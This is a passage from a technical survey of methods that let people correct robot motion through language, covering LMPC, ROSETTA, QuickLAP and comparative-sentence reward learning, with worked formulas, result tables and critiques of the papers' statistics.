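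Such a constraint rules out every plan that violates it, whatever weights the language model has set, while a cost term only raises the plan's total cost. Suppose that, before any collision penalty, a plan that clips a pedestrian costs 12 and a plan that goes around costs 30. If a collision added only 10, the planner would still choose the first plan, at 22. A badly chosen weight elsewhere in the cost function could create this situation.

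This is why the reversed cost term would have done limited harm. A robot that minimises its distance to the nearest person drives up to that person, but its plan must stop before overlapping with them. The constraint doesn't correct the mistake, so someone who asked for more distance would still end up with the robot close to them.

The protection also depends on the planner's assumption that pedestrians keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. Someone who turns round suddenly may end up closer than the plan allowed. The constraint leaves no buffer beyond the two radii, and it permits a fast pass at 15 centimetres. Sixty runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 5% per run. The team never ran the robot with deliberately wrong weights, which would have been a much harder test of the constraints.

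In ChatMPC, the correction changes the constraint itself, so the constraint's protection depends on keeping γ at or below 1. Hey Robot! avoids this problem by leaving its constraints fixed, but this means a user can't enlarge the hard limit for a frail relative and can only add distance through a cost term.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a later system for cars that keeps the ratings but multiplies each result by a constant chosen by an expert before passing it to the controller. The planner draws many random variations of a plan and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. It applies a very large penalty, rather than a strict constraint, to any plan whose estimated collision probability exceeds 5%. The language model can't change this penalty, but it can adjust a milder one on lower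 risks.

Dividing by the mean matters here because it keeps the adjustable weights from becoming comparable to the fixed penalty. With six ratings between 1 and 10, no weight can exceed four times its nominal value.

Before any change takes effect, the language model describes it in plain words and the user confirms or corrects it. This should catch many misunderstandings, such as treating "I am feeling dizzy" as a request for speed. It is less useful against the failure with "be smoother", because the user sees only the description and not the numbers. If the model describes the change as a smoother ride but raises the other ratings by more than the smoothness rating, the user will approve a change that lowers the smoothness weights.

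## Language Model Predictive Control: rewriting reward code turn by turn

Hey Robot! writes new code only when its existing cost terms can't satisfy a request. In Language to Rewards, the 2023 system by Yu and colleagues, the language model turns every sentence from the user into a short program that sets weights and target values. An optimiser then turns the resulting reward function into motion. Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC) keeps this interface and trains the language model on earlier chats between people and robots, so that people need to give fewer corrections.

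### Weights and targets as lines of code

The reward function in Language to Rewards adds up penalty terms like the earlier one for the distance to the cup, each with its own weight and target value. GPT-4 sets these numbers by filling in a template that describes the motion in words, then translating the description into code. MuJoCo MPC, a planner that runs on a physics simulator, searches for the actions with the highest reward.

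Yu and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a hand. Their system reliably solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a system whose language model could only combine ready-made skills. Most of the tasks were new instructions rather than corrections, so the result gives little evidence of how well the system handles corrections.

*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) changed the code in two ways. A single prompt now produces both the description and the program, with the description written as comments between the lines of code. The program can also chain several reward functions and set when the robot moves from one to the next, for example once an apple reaches a height of 25 centimetres.

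The prompt for their robot dog includes an example of a correction. The dog is standing normally when the user types "Stand a bit taller". In simplified form, this is the program before the correction:

```
set_torso_targets(height=0.3, velocity_xy=(0, 0), turning_speed=0)
for foot in all_feet:
    set_foot_pos_targets(foot, lift_height=0)
```

And this is the program after it:

```
set_torso_targets(height=0.4, velocity_xy=(0, 0), turning_speed=0)
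for foot in all_feet:
    set_foot_pos_targets(foot, lift_height=0)
```

Heights are in metres, so "a bit" adds 10 centimetres, a third of the original height. This example appears at the start of every chat about the dog, and it may well affect how large a change the model makes for "a bit" elsewhere. The model's only other guidance is an instruction to make its best guess at numerical values.

After each message, the model must write out the whole program again with the revision included. Earlier corrections therefore carry over. For example, the height of 0.4 remains in the code when the next message is about a paw. But the model can also change or drop a line that the person never mentioned.

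### Learning within a chat and between chats

Within a chat, the model adapts by using the earlier messages and programs in its input, so it can interpret what "a bit more" refers to. This adaptation doesn't change the network's parameters and doesn't carry over to the next chat.

Between chats, Liang and colleagues fine-tune the model, Google's PaLM 2-S, which means that they continue its training on new data. They write a finished chat as a sequence

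prompt, h₀, c₀, h₁, c₁, …, h_T, c_T, success,

where each h is a message from the person and each c is the program that the model wrote in reply. The model learns to predict the rest of this sequence, including what the person will type next. The team calls this version LMPC-Rollouts. Its training data came from 299 successful chats, to which the team added machine-written rewordings of the users' messages. Adding failed chats to the training data lowered success on unseen tasks by 14 percentage points.

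In a new chat, LMPC-Rollouts uses these predictions to choose its next program:

1. The model writes eight possible continuations of the chat, with some randomness, including the messages it expects from the user.
2. The software looks for continuations that reach the end of the chat within a length limit, and treats those as successful.
3. Among these it picks the one with the fewest turns. If none has finished, it picks one at random.
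4. It returns only the first program from that continuation, and starts again when the real user replies.

Suppose three of the eight continuations never finish, four finish after three more turns, and one finishes after a single turn. The robot then gets the program from the single-turn continuation. If the user still isn't satisfied, the model reads the actual complaint and writes eight new continuations. An MPC controller plans motion the same way.

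A continuation is short when the model predicts that the user will soon be satisfied. The model learned only from successful chats, so the rule may favour overly optimistic predictions. The experiments don't separate the benefits of this search from those of the training. In their reply to reviewers, Liang and colleagues agree that separating them would be valuable but leave it for later work.

LMPC-Skip, a simpler variant, learns to predict only the final program of a successful chat. It writes one answer per message and doesn't predict the user's replies. This trains it to get the task right immediately, but not to predict the exchange of complaints and revisions that leads to a working program.

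### The study with 35 users

The team recruited 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers. They typed messages in a browser window next to a simulation of the robot, and had at most seven rounds to teach it a task. There were 78 tasks and five types of robot: the dog, a mobile robot with an arm, a two-armed robot with grippers, a pair of industrial arms without grippers, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. The software chose the robot, the task and the language model at random, and users didn't know which model they were talking to. The users themselves decided whether the robot had succeeded.

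On tasks that were not in the training data, the results were as follows:

| Model | Success overall | Success after the first message | Success after later messages | Mean messages in successful chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
| PaLM 2-S with retrieved examples | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 2.0 |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 |

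The second row is a comparison system that looks up successful programs for similar requests and adds them to the prompt.

The averages of 2.4 and 1.9 include the first instruction, although Liang and colleagues describe the drop as a reduction in human corrections. A successful chat therefore took 1.4 corrections on average before the training and 0.9 after it. These averages exclude failed chats, in which people usually typed far more.

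LMPC-Skip was best at the first attempt, but LMPC-Rollouts was best at using the feedback that followed. Of the chats that the first program left unsolved, LMPC-Rollouts went on to solve 48%, LMPC-Skip 31% and the original model 27%. This comparison is fairer to LMPC-Skip than the table, because a model that solves more tasks immediately has fewer chats left to solve through feedback. The remaining chats are probably also harder, which makes the 48% more impressive. The higher overall success of LMPC-Rollouts therefore didn't come only from better first guesses.

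The paper is inconsistent about which tasks were unseen. The main text gives the number as 27, while the appendix lists about 50, including every task for the pair of industrial arms and the three-fingered hand. This is less worrying because, in a separate experiment, LMPC-Rollouts trained only on the other three robots still had a success rate on these two robots 31.5 percentage points above the original model's. A second round of training, on chats with the improved models, brought no further gain on unseen tasks.

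The paper doesn't report how well the system handled comparatives. Two of the tasks were "Move the cube a little bit to the left" and "Move the cube further away from the robot", but both were training tasks, and the paper combines their results with the rest. Separate figures would be unreliable anyway, since the median number of chats per model per task was four.

### Ratings of individual corrections

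Users could also rate each program as good or bad. A good rating meant that the robot had responded correctly to the latest message, even if it hadn't finished the task. On unseen tasks, the share of good ratings after the first turn rose from 18.1% to 26.5%. This looks like the most direct measure of whether corrections worked, and it suggests that about three in four still failed after training.

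That reading is unreliable because the paper's measure, the proportion of positively rated turns after the first, doesn't specify how to count an unrated turn or one that ended a chat. According to the appendix, rating a program was optional and users ended a successful chat with a separate button, so they could report a success without rating the program that produced it. If unrated successes count against the model, the rate is too low. If every successful ending counts as a good rating, the rate rises whenever more chats succeed, even if the responses along the way are no better.

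A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the initial data, failed chats ran for five to six turns on average. The table below assumes 5.5 turns for both models and gives numbers per 100 chats on unseen tasks:

| | PaLM 2-S | LMPC-Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Later turns in successful chats | 55 | 60 |
| Later turns in failed chats | 273 | 152 |
| Later turns that ended a chat in success | 22 | 32 |
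| Successful endings as a share of all later turns | 7% | 15% |

Successful endings as a share of later turns rise by 8 percentage points, almost exactly as much as good ratings did. If the team counted these endings as good, the endings could explain the entire improvement in ratings.

The table also shows that most later turns come from failed chats. A correction that solves the problem ends the chat, while a user whose robot keeps failing can add up to six more turns. The rate therefore mostly describes chats that were going badly. It also doesn't separate the direction of a change from its size. A user who asked for "a bit taller" might well press "bad" if the robot dog raised itself too far, even though it moved the right way.

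Liang and colleagues also used a language model to sort failures by cause. The share of chats with code that didn't respond to the user's feedback fell from 16.8% with the original model to 11.3% with LMPC-Rollouts. This supports the idea that training made the model more responsive, but the figures depend on how accurately the language model sorted the failures.

### From simulation to real robots

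The team then tried eight tasks on a real robot dog and a real mobile robot with an arm, using models trained only on chats about simulated robots. Average success rose from 53.8% with the original model to 75% with LMPC-Rollouts. Users made only four or five attempts per task with each model, and most of the gain came from two dog tasks, hopping and trotting. Successful chats averaged 2.9 messages with both models, so the reduction seen in simulation did not appear.

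Some failures came from inaccurate simulation rather than from language. In simulation, LMPC-Rollouts always got the arm to knock over a can, but on the real robot it succeeded in only one of five attempts. The simulated can fell over at a lower hand speed than the real one, so a push that worked in simulation was too slow in the laboratory. A person can then say "faster", but the planner still relies on a simulator that overestimates the effect of a slow push.

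### Treating every user as a top user

Some people taught the robots much more successfully than others. Liang and colleagues scored each user's success on the training tasks, giving more credit for difficult ones. Success on a task at which 80% of attempts failed counted four times as much as success on one at which 20% failed. In the training data, they labelled the 10 highest-scoring of the 35 users "top-user" and gave everyone else an individual label. When the trained model is in use, it receives the "top-user" label for everyone, so it predicts how the chat would go with a skilled teacher and chooses its code accordingly.

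Removing the labels lowered success on unseen tasks by 10.5 percentage points for LMPC-Rollouts and 26.1 for LMPC-Skip. Training LMPC-Rollouts only on the top users' chats, which covered just 11 training tasks, lowered success by 21.7 points. The team ran these comparisons only on the dog and the mobile robot.

It is less clear why these people were better teachers. GPT-4 classified their messages as kinder than other users' and less likely to contain exact numbers. The team found the second difference surprising and describes both findings as preliminary. If the second holds up, people may not need to give exact numbers to teach a robot well, though top users may have had tasks for which numbers were less useful.

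Liang and colleagues note early in their paper that "move a bit to the left" may call for different changes for different users, and that a good model should learn the difference. The labels could also have helped with this, but using the same label for everyone removes the information the model would need to distinguish between users. The model can still learn what a person means during a chat, for instance from the reply "no, less than that", but it doesn't keep that knowledge for the next chat.

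### ROSETTA: a new policy after each preference

A correction in LMPC takes effect as soon as the user runs the new program. A full turn took a median of 56 seconds, including the time to type the next message, and users spent most of that time watching the robot. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, also has a language model write new reward code after each comment, but uses the code to train a new policy by reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error.

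Freelancers watched a video of a simulated arm and commented on it in their own words. GPT-4o rewrote each comment as a clear instruction, using images and object positions from the video. One example in its prompt turns "the block can go further" into "Move Cube 1 further to the right", because the cube had been moving right. The instruction specifies the direction but not the distance. GPT-4o then planned the stages of the task, and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the reward code. The team trained policies on up to three versions of each generated reward function, and the person picked the result they liked best.

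When a person wrote "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", the model's new code subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the measured speed exceeded 0.02. This follows a rule in the prompt that a request to go slowly should become a fixed upper limit on speed, with no extra reward for going even slower. The limit keeps the robot from stalling, but the model has to guess where to set it. Because the rule doesn't tie the limit to the previous speed, the new code may not slow the robot. For example, a limit of 0.02 has no effect on a motion that already ran at 0.015.

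Srivastava and colleagues tested 116 preferences in 35 sequences of two to four, with each new comment responding to the previous result. People were more satisfied after 86% of the preferences, and the policies had an average success rate of 87%. Satisfaction barely changed over several rounds, from 90% after the first preference to 89.5% after the fourth, but the success rate fell from 94.6% to 78.1%. In a smaller test with cubes on a real arm, the success rate averaged 72.5% after the first preference and 80% after the second.

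The success rate depends on the generated code's own definition of success. When the model failed to act on an unusually worded comment and barely changed the old code, the policy could score well while repeating the behaviour the person wanted to change. The satisfaction figure comes directly from people, but they had chosen the best of several policies. The team had also told them to avoid certain requests, such as pausing partway through a motion or pursuing several goals at once.

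ROSETTA was compared with Eureka and Text2Reward, two earlier systems that also write reward code, with a single round of feedback for each system. ROSETTA did much better when a comment changed the task, but it had no clear advantage for corrections in the narrow sense, where the person only corrected how the robot carried out the same task.

The reported results cover success and satisfaction but not the time per update. Every preference requires new training runs so, unlike with LMPC, a person can't adjust the motion while watching it.

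Rewriting old code can also carry mistakes forward. In one sequence, the reward code placed the target for picking up an apple 10 centimetres too high. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck, and the model copied the error into the next reward function. The new policy kept reaching for the apple without lowering the gripper far enough, and its success rate was zero.

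## QuickLAP: updating reward weights from speech and steering

Someone in a car can correct it by steering as well as by speaking. QuickLAP, which Abi Nader and colleagues first published in November 2025, combines both kinds of correction to update the car's reward weights. It does this with a short formula, whereas LMPC and ROSETTA write new code after a correction. The car's MPC planner then uses the updated weights in its next plan.

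Speech and steering corrections are each ambiguous on their own. Suppose the car is about to pass close to a traffic cone and the driver pulls the wheel to the left. This takes the car further from the cone, but also away from the middle of its lane and towards a puddle. The driver may want more room around cones, or may want to change lanes. If the driver says "Stay away!", a lane change is an unlikely explanation, but the words alone could refer to the cone, the puddle or another car. Combined with the steering, they most likely refer to the cone, because the driver steered away from it.

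### Learning from the steering wheel alone

QuickLAP extends a method for physical corrections that Bajcsy and colleagues introduced in 2017. Let ξ_R be the trajectory the robot planned and ξ_H the one that results from the person's push. The push changes the feature values by

ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R).

The method assumes that people push a robot towards trajectories that score higher under their own weights θ, and that they avoid large pushes because these take effort. The probability of a push then grows with

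exp(θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²),

where λ sets how much the effort counts. The effort term doesn't contain θ, so it has no influence on which weights fit the push best. Weights fit well if they reward whatever the push increased. On its own this would favour ever larger weights, so the method also assumes that the true weights lie near the old ones. The best compromise is

θ′ = θ + α·ΔΦ,

where α is a step size.

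Suppose the driver's pull on the wheel raises the cone-distance feature by 0.5 and lowers the lane-keeping feature by 0.3. With α = 1, the weight on cone distance correctly rises by 0.5, but the weight on lane keeping falls by 0.3. The car may then leave its lane more readily on an empty road, which the driver did not want.

### Two calls to the language model

QuickLAP uses the sentence to separate the intended change from the side effects of the push. GPT-4o receives the sentence, a list of features, and how much the push raised or lowered each one. The driving tests used up to six features: closeness to the desired speed, closeness to the middle of the lane, staying on the road, and distance from cones, cars and puddles. For each feature, the model returns a value r, which is 1 if the sentence concerns the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt includes a warning that a feature may be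 irrelevant even if the push changed it a lot.

GPT-4o then receives the sentence again, this time with the current weights, and returns two more numbers for each feature. The shift μ is how much the weight should change. The confidence m, between 0 and 1, measures how certain that shift is. After "Stay away from cones", the model should mark only the cone feature, with a large shift and high confidence. After a bare "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, it may mark both, with smaller shifts and moderate confidence.

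The published prompt is inconsistent about whether a weight change can be negative. It first specifies the size of the change as a number between 0 and 6, but later specifies a change "with direction". If the model keeps to the stated range, it can't propose a lower weight, so a driver who tells the car to be less careful around puddles would still have to steer to lower that weight. The simulated drives don't show whether this matters, because every instruction in them is for more caution.

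"Slower" is also a problem, because it calls for a lower target value, as in Hey Robot!, and QuickLAP changes only weights. The distance features have a similar limit. They compare the distance to a fixed safe distance and never exceed 1, so a higher weight can't give a driver more room than the safe distance.

### Deriving the update

QuickLAP looks for the weights that are most probable given the push, the model's output and the old weights. It does this for each feature separately. Let x = θ′ − θ be the change in one weight. The most probable x is the one that maximises

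x·ΔΦ − (Λ/2)·x² − (μ − x)²/(2σ²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- ΔΦ is the amount by which the push changed this feature.
- Λ sets how strongly the old weight resists change. It equals 1/(α(r + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, so it is small for a marked feature and very large for an unmarked one.
- μ is the shift that the language model proposed.
- σ² is the variance of that proposal, meaning how far it might be from the truth. It is close to zero when the confidence m is close to 1, and becomes very large as m approaches 0.

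The first term favours a change in the direction of the push, the second keeps the weight near its old value, and the last favours a change close to μ. At the maximum, the slope of the whole expression is zero:

ΔΦ − Λx + (μ − x)/σ² = 0.

Multiplying by σ² and collecting the terms with x gives x·(Λσ² + 1) = σ²ΔΦ + μ. The update is therefore

θ′ = θ + κ(σ²ΔΦ + μ), with κ = 1/(Λσ² + 1).

The formula is easier to read in another form. The same change can also be written as

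x = κ·μ + (1 − κ)·ΔΦ/Λ,

which is a weighted average of two proposals. The language model proposes μ, and the push alone would give ΔΦ/Λ. The number κ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share that the language model's proposal gets. The table works this out for ΔΦ = 0.5 and μ = 2:

| Feature | Confidence | Λ | σ² | κ | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | High | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.86 |
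| Marked | Low | 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Unmarked | High | 100 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Unmarked | Low | 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

For a marked feature, low confidence brings the change in weight close to 0.5, the result of the push alone. This is a sensible way to limit a language-based update, because a vague remark then does little harm as long as the driver steered well. If the push didn't affect the feature, ΔΦ is zero and the formula gives 1.82 with high confidence and 0.18 with low confidence.

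In practice the result would be zero in both cases. To prevent instability, Abi Nader and colleagues limit the size of μ to five times the size of ΔΦ. Speech can therefore enlarge a weight change that comes from steering, but it can't cause one on its own. If a driver steers around a cone and adds "and keep away from puddles" where there are none, the weight on puddles doesn't change.

With the team's own value of ε, one millionth, Λ is about a million for an unmarked feature, so the weight changes by practically zero rather than by the 0.19 in the third row of the table. But if the model returns a confidence of exactly 1, σ² is zero, κ is 1, and the weight moves by the full μ whether or not the model marked the feature. Capping the confidence at 0.99 would prevent this.

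The first section's proof that raising a feature's weight can't lower that feature assumes that the other weights don't change. The marks also help to meet this condition, because they keep the other weights still. A push without words usually breaks it, because the push changes the weights of all the features it affects.

### Simulated drivers

The team first tested the method on a simulated driver with fixed true reward weights, which the planner used to compute how the driver would steer. Each drive included up to four corrections, each paired with one of six written sentences, from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone."

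Three versions of the method learned from the same corrections. One used only the push. Another used the push and the marks, so that only relevant weights changed, but ignored μ and m. The last was the full QuickLAP. The error measures how far the learned weights are from the true ones after both lists have the same overall length, so zero means that all the ratios between weights are right. After four corrections the errors were as follows:

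| Scene | Push only | Push and marks | QuickLAP | Reduction against push only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, cones, puddles and cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

QuickLAP had the lowest error of the three in every scene, but the abstract's claim that it reduces error by over 70% is too strong. The claim holds only for the two simple scenes, and only just for one of them. Averaged over all four scenes, the error falls by 59%. The reduction relative to the version with marks exceeds 70% only in the scene with a cone and a puddle.

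The standard error reported for that scene is also impossible. Abi Nader and colleagues give a mean error of 0.0761 over the six sentences, with a standard error of 0.1090. These errors can't be negative, and the standard error of six non-negative numbers can't exceed their mean. The mean agrees with the separate results for each sentence, so the standard error is probably the incorrect number.

The gains are probably smaller in the scenes with cars because none of the six sentences mentions a car, although the true weight on distance from cars is 50, higher than the 40 for cones. The sentences help GPT-4o hold the other weights steady, including the one on cars that the method still has to learn. Marking only the features that a remark concerns is right for a single correction, but the method then learns almost nothing about other cars from four remarks about cones.

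The wording of the correction affected the average error less than one might expect. The error was highest for "Be careful.", at 0.277, and lowest for "Steer clear of the cone.", at 0.167. The other four phrasings gave errors between 0.188 and 0.209, and "Stay away from that thing." did as well as "Stay away from construction zones." GPT-4o also received the feature changes, so it could infer what "that thing" was from the rise in cone distance.

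In the four-lane scene, the language-only version, which left the push out of the formula, had an error of 0.202, as good as the full method's 0.206. But GPT-4o still received the feature changes caused by the push, so the comparison shows only that adding the push to the formula brought no benefit once the language model had already used it. GPT-4o's access to these changes also reveals a flaw in the derivation, which treats the push and μ as separate evidence. If μ already reflects the push, the update partly counts it twice.

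Abi Nader and colleagues presented a later version of the paper at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. It adds a test in which the model receives the sentence but no information about the push. The model did worse without that information, especially in complex scenes. The team leaves corrections by speech alone for later work.

The 2026 version also adds a simulated robot arm that carries a block to a target while avoiding another block. Avoiding the obstacle takes the arm away from the target, so a push again changes two features at once. The error was 0.102 with the push only, 0.100 with the push and marks, 0.043 with language only and 0.044 with QuickLAP. The marks made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the shift and the confidence. One of the six sentences for the arm was "AHH!", which gives no direction, so GPT-4o has to rely on the feature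 changes.

### Fifteen people at a steering wheel

The experiments first used real speech in a study of 15 people, aged 22 to 35 and many with a technical background. They sat at a gaming steering wheel and spoke into a laptop's microphone, and Whisper transcribed their speech. Each person tried three versions (push only, language only and QuickLAP) in different scenes. The experimenters showed participants the driving they should teach. Participants then corrected the car and watched how it drove with the new weights.

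QuickLAP, which combines both signals, had significantly lower error than language only (p = 0.015) or push only (p = 0.040), and participants ranked it above both. With 15 participants, this is moderate evidence, but it comes from the people whose speech the method has to handle.

Language alone probably lost its advantage because participants didn't talk like the simulated driver. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the features. The nearest feature measures how well the car stays in the middle of whichever lane it is in. Abi Nader and colleagues explain that QuickLAP relies more on the push in such cases. A push can't create a feature for the right lane, but it can move the existing weights in a useful direction.

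The 2026 version also describes a participant who pronounced "cone" as "coin". The language model inferred the right word because the scene contained a cone and no coin. Another participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. With ΔΦ = −0.5 and μ = 2, the formula still raises the weight by 1.77 if the confidence is high. The push-only method would have lowered it by 0.5, so the next plan could have taken the car closer to the obstacle.

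People's ratings were more mixed. Understandability averaged 3.83 for QuickLAP, 3.40 for language only and 2.03 for push only, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 6. QuickLAP's score was significantly higher than that of push only, but not that of language only. Ease of use averaged 2.53 for QuickLAP, below the middle of the scale and not significantly above the other two. This may be partly because all three methods shared an interface that required participants to turn the wheel to start every recording, even when the method used only their words.

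Abi Nader and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 expert users, who corrected the robot arm with a 3D mouse and a microphone. QuickLAP and the language-only version had similar errors, and both did better than the push-only version. Experts may choose words that fit the robot's features more closely, which would explain why language alone was enough for them but not for the drivers.

Each spoken correction took roughly three to six seconds to process: about a second of recording, one or two seconds of transcription and two calls to the language model. Computing the formula takes almost no time. The delay matters less for a car than it did for Hey Robot!, because the driver can steer immediately and only the lasting change to the reward weights is delayed. The team expects smaller models and on-device transcription to bring the delay below one second.

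### Whether the shifts and confidences can be trusted

The derivation assumes that the language model is calibrated, meaning that the shift μ is right on average and m reflects how far off μ may be. But m is just a number that GPT-4o outputs after being told to be conservative, and the formula is very sensitive to m when the words and the push disagree.

QuickLAP converts confidence to variance by

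σ² = k²·(1 − m)²/(m + 0.001)².

With k = 1.2, the scale that Abi Nader and colleagues list, the variances of 0.1 and 10 in the earlier table correspond to confidences of about 0.79 and 0.27. For the driver who steers towards the obstacle, with ΔΦ = −0.5 and μ = 2, the weight rises by 0.53 at a confidence of 0.5 but falls by 0.22 at 0.3. The change switches direction at about 0.37, and a language model's guesses are probably not precise enough to determine whether a remark belongs above or below that value.

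Overconfidence would be most harmful for a sentence such as "move to the right lane". If the model takes it as a remark about lane keeping and gives high confidence, the weight changes by nearly the full μ and the push has little influence. QuickLAP's good results with real speech suggest that this didn't happen too often, but they don't test the confidences directly. The simulations could have been used for such a test, since the true weights are known there, by grouping the shifts by confidence and checking whether those with high confidence were closer to the missing amount. The team calls calibration an open problem and suggests giving the model labelled examples or using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into ranges with a known error rate.

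A more basic problem is that the prompt limits each shift μ to 6, although μ is supposed to estimate the whole gap between the current weight and the true one. In three of the four scenes, the true weight on cone distance is 40, so μ can't be right on average unless the weight starts at 34 or more, no matter how well the model understands the sentence.

### What the error measure ignores

This shortfall hardly shows in the results, because the error measure rescales both lists of weights to length 1 before comparing them. The squared distance between the lists is then 2 − 2·cos φ, which depends only on the angle φ between them. By this formula, the push-only error of 0.692 in the simplest scene corresponds to an angle of 49 degrees, and QuickLAP's 0.207 to 26 degrees. The published formula also divides by the number of features, but the published errors probably leave this step out, because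 otherwise the push-only weights would point 113 degrees away from the true ones, which would be strange after four perfectly steered corrections.

As in Hey Robot!, only the ratios between weights matter for a single plan, so ignoring their scale is correct. But the largest weights dominate the angle. In the simplest scene, the true weights are 40 for cone distance, 20 for staying on the road, 5 for speed and 2.5 for lane keeping. A method that got the first three exactly right and set lane keeping to zero would have an error of only 0.003, although its car would have no reason to stay in its lane.

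The scale of the weights does matter for the next correction, because QuickLAP adds to the weights, whereas ChatMPC multiplies its parameters. If one car has weights of 1 for cone distance and 1 for lane keeping, and another has 20 and 20, they drive identically and have the same measured error. If both drivers then say "stay away from the cone" and both cone weights rise by 2, cone distance counts three times as much as lane keeping in the first car but only 1.1 times as much in the second. GPT-4o receives the current weights and could propose a larger shift for the second car, but even the maximum shift of 6 would bring the ratio only to 1.3. The same words and steering can therefore make one car take a wide detour and hardly change the other's path.

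## Learning a reward from comparative sentences alone

Yang and colleagues' method learns a reward function from a series of sentences, such as "move farther from the stove", that a person types while watching a robot arm. It represents each trajectory as a point and each sentence as an arrow in the same space. The method doesn't require the person to push the robot, and it doesn't prompt a language model for any number, whereas QuickLAP relies on GPT-4o to propose how far each weight should move.

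### Trajectories as points, sentences as arrows

A neural network turns each trajectory's camera images, arm sensor readings and actions into a list of numbers, e. T5, a language model from Google, turns each sentence into a list of the same length, u. The team trains both networks on pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. If B is faster, the sentence might be "move faster", even if most people would prefer A. The described change is therefore an improvement only when the person wants it.

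For each example, training minimises

−log sigmoid(u·(e_B − e_A)), with sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The product u·(e_B − e_A) is positive when the arrow points roughly from A to B. The loss is 0.31 for a product of 1, 0.69 for 0 and 1.31 for −1. Another term keeps trajectory vectors no longer than about 1 and sentence vectors close to length 1. Without it, the networks could lower the loss just by making all the vectors longer.

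On trajectories and sentences not used in training, the product had the right sign in 84.9% of cases for a simulated arm lifting a cube and 82.9% for another pressing a button, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team trained only the trajectory network and left T5 unchanged, the figures fell to 76.3% and 73.4%. One likely reason is that "faster" and "slower" occur in similar contexts in ordinary text, so a language model that hasn't been adapted to the task may not give them opposite vectors.

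The size of the language model seems to matter much less. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, an earlier workshop version by Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), used three sizes of the language model BERT. The trained networks gave the correct sentence an average probability of 0.861 with the smallest BERT and 0.871 with the largest.

### What the choice of sentence reveals

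Once the space exists, the method can learn one person's reward function r, a neural network that gives each point a score. After the person comments on trajectory e with sentence u, the method imagines an improved trajectory at the point e + u. No robot has to carry it out. The method then assumes that the person prefers e + u to e, with probability

P = sigmoid(r(e + u) − r(e)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. Yang and colleagues also use the fact that the person could have commented on something else. Someone who asks for more distance from the stove probably cares more about that than about speed, at least for this motion. The method therefore samples other sentences u′ from a stored list and assumes that the person also prefers e + u to each e + u′. Training adjusts r to make all these preferences more probable.

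The effect is easiest to follow if r is a weighted sum, r(e) = θ·e. Then e cancels, and the two probabilities become sigmoid(θ·u) and sigmoid(θ·(u − u′)). A training step on the preference for e + u over e changes the weights to

θ_new = θ + η·(1 − P)·u,

where η is a step size. The weights move along the arrow, and they move less if they already predicted the preference. The comparisons with other sentences work the same way, with u − u′ in place of u.

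Take a space with only two axes, speed and distance from a pan. "Faster" is the arrow (1, 0), "slower" is (−1, 0) and "further from the pan" is (0, 1). The person says "further from the pan". The table gives the probability of each assumed preference under four possible lists of weights:

| Weights (speed, distance) | "Further" preferred to no change | "Further" preferred to "faster" | "Further" preferred to "slower" |
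|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| (−2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| (1, −2) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The comparison with no change makes every negative distance weight unlikely, which covers half of all possible weights. The other two columns also make weights unlikely if they favor speed over distance, whether the speed weight is positive or negative. Only a quarter of the possible weights fit all three comparisons, those with a positive distance weight larger than the absolute value of the speed weight. A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. The comparisons don't rule out any weights completely, so later sentences can make weights likely again after an earlier one made them unlikely.

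That matters when the same person watches an arm that stays well clear of the pan but moves too fast. With weights of (−1, 2), they may reasonably say "slower". The method then takes this to mean that they prefer "slower" to "further", which has a probability of only 0.27 under their true weights. Because e has cancelled, a weighted sum can't account for the arm already being far enough away, but a neural network can learn that extra distance is worth little once the arm is far from the pan.

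The simulated people in the experiments do take the present motion into account. They comment on feature i with a probability proportional to

exp(θᵢ·[Φᵢ(ξ*) − Φᵢ(ξ)]),

where Φᵢ is the measured feature, ξ the trajectory they watched and ξ* the best one under their weights. Suppose that moving to the best distance would add 1.6 to the reward and moving to the best speed would add 0.3. The person then mentions distance 79% of the time and speed 21%. If the distance is already right, its gain is zero and they mention speed 57% of the time. Having picked a feature, they use a random sentence about it from the stored list.

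### Improving one trajectory directly

The same space also allows corrections without a reward function. The person comments on a trajectory e, and the method searches a fixed set of recorded trajectories for the e′ with the highest value of

u·(e′ − e)/(‖e′‖·‖e‖).

Yang and colleagues call this cosine similarity. A true cosine would divide by the lengths of u and of the difference e′ − e, and the two versions can pick different trajectories. In this invented example, the arm is at (0.6, 0.8) on the axes of speed and distance from the pan, and the person says "slower":

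| Candidate (speed, distance) | Published formula | True cosine |
|---|---|---|
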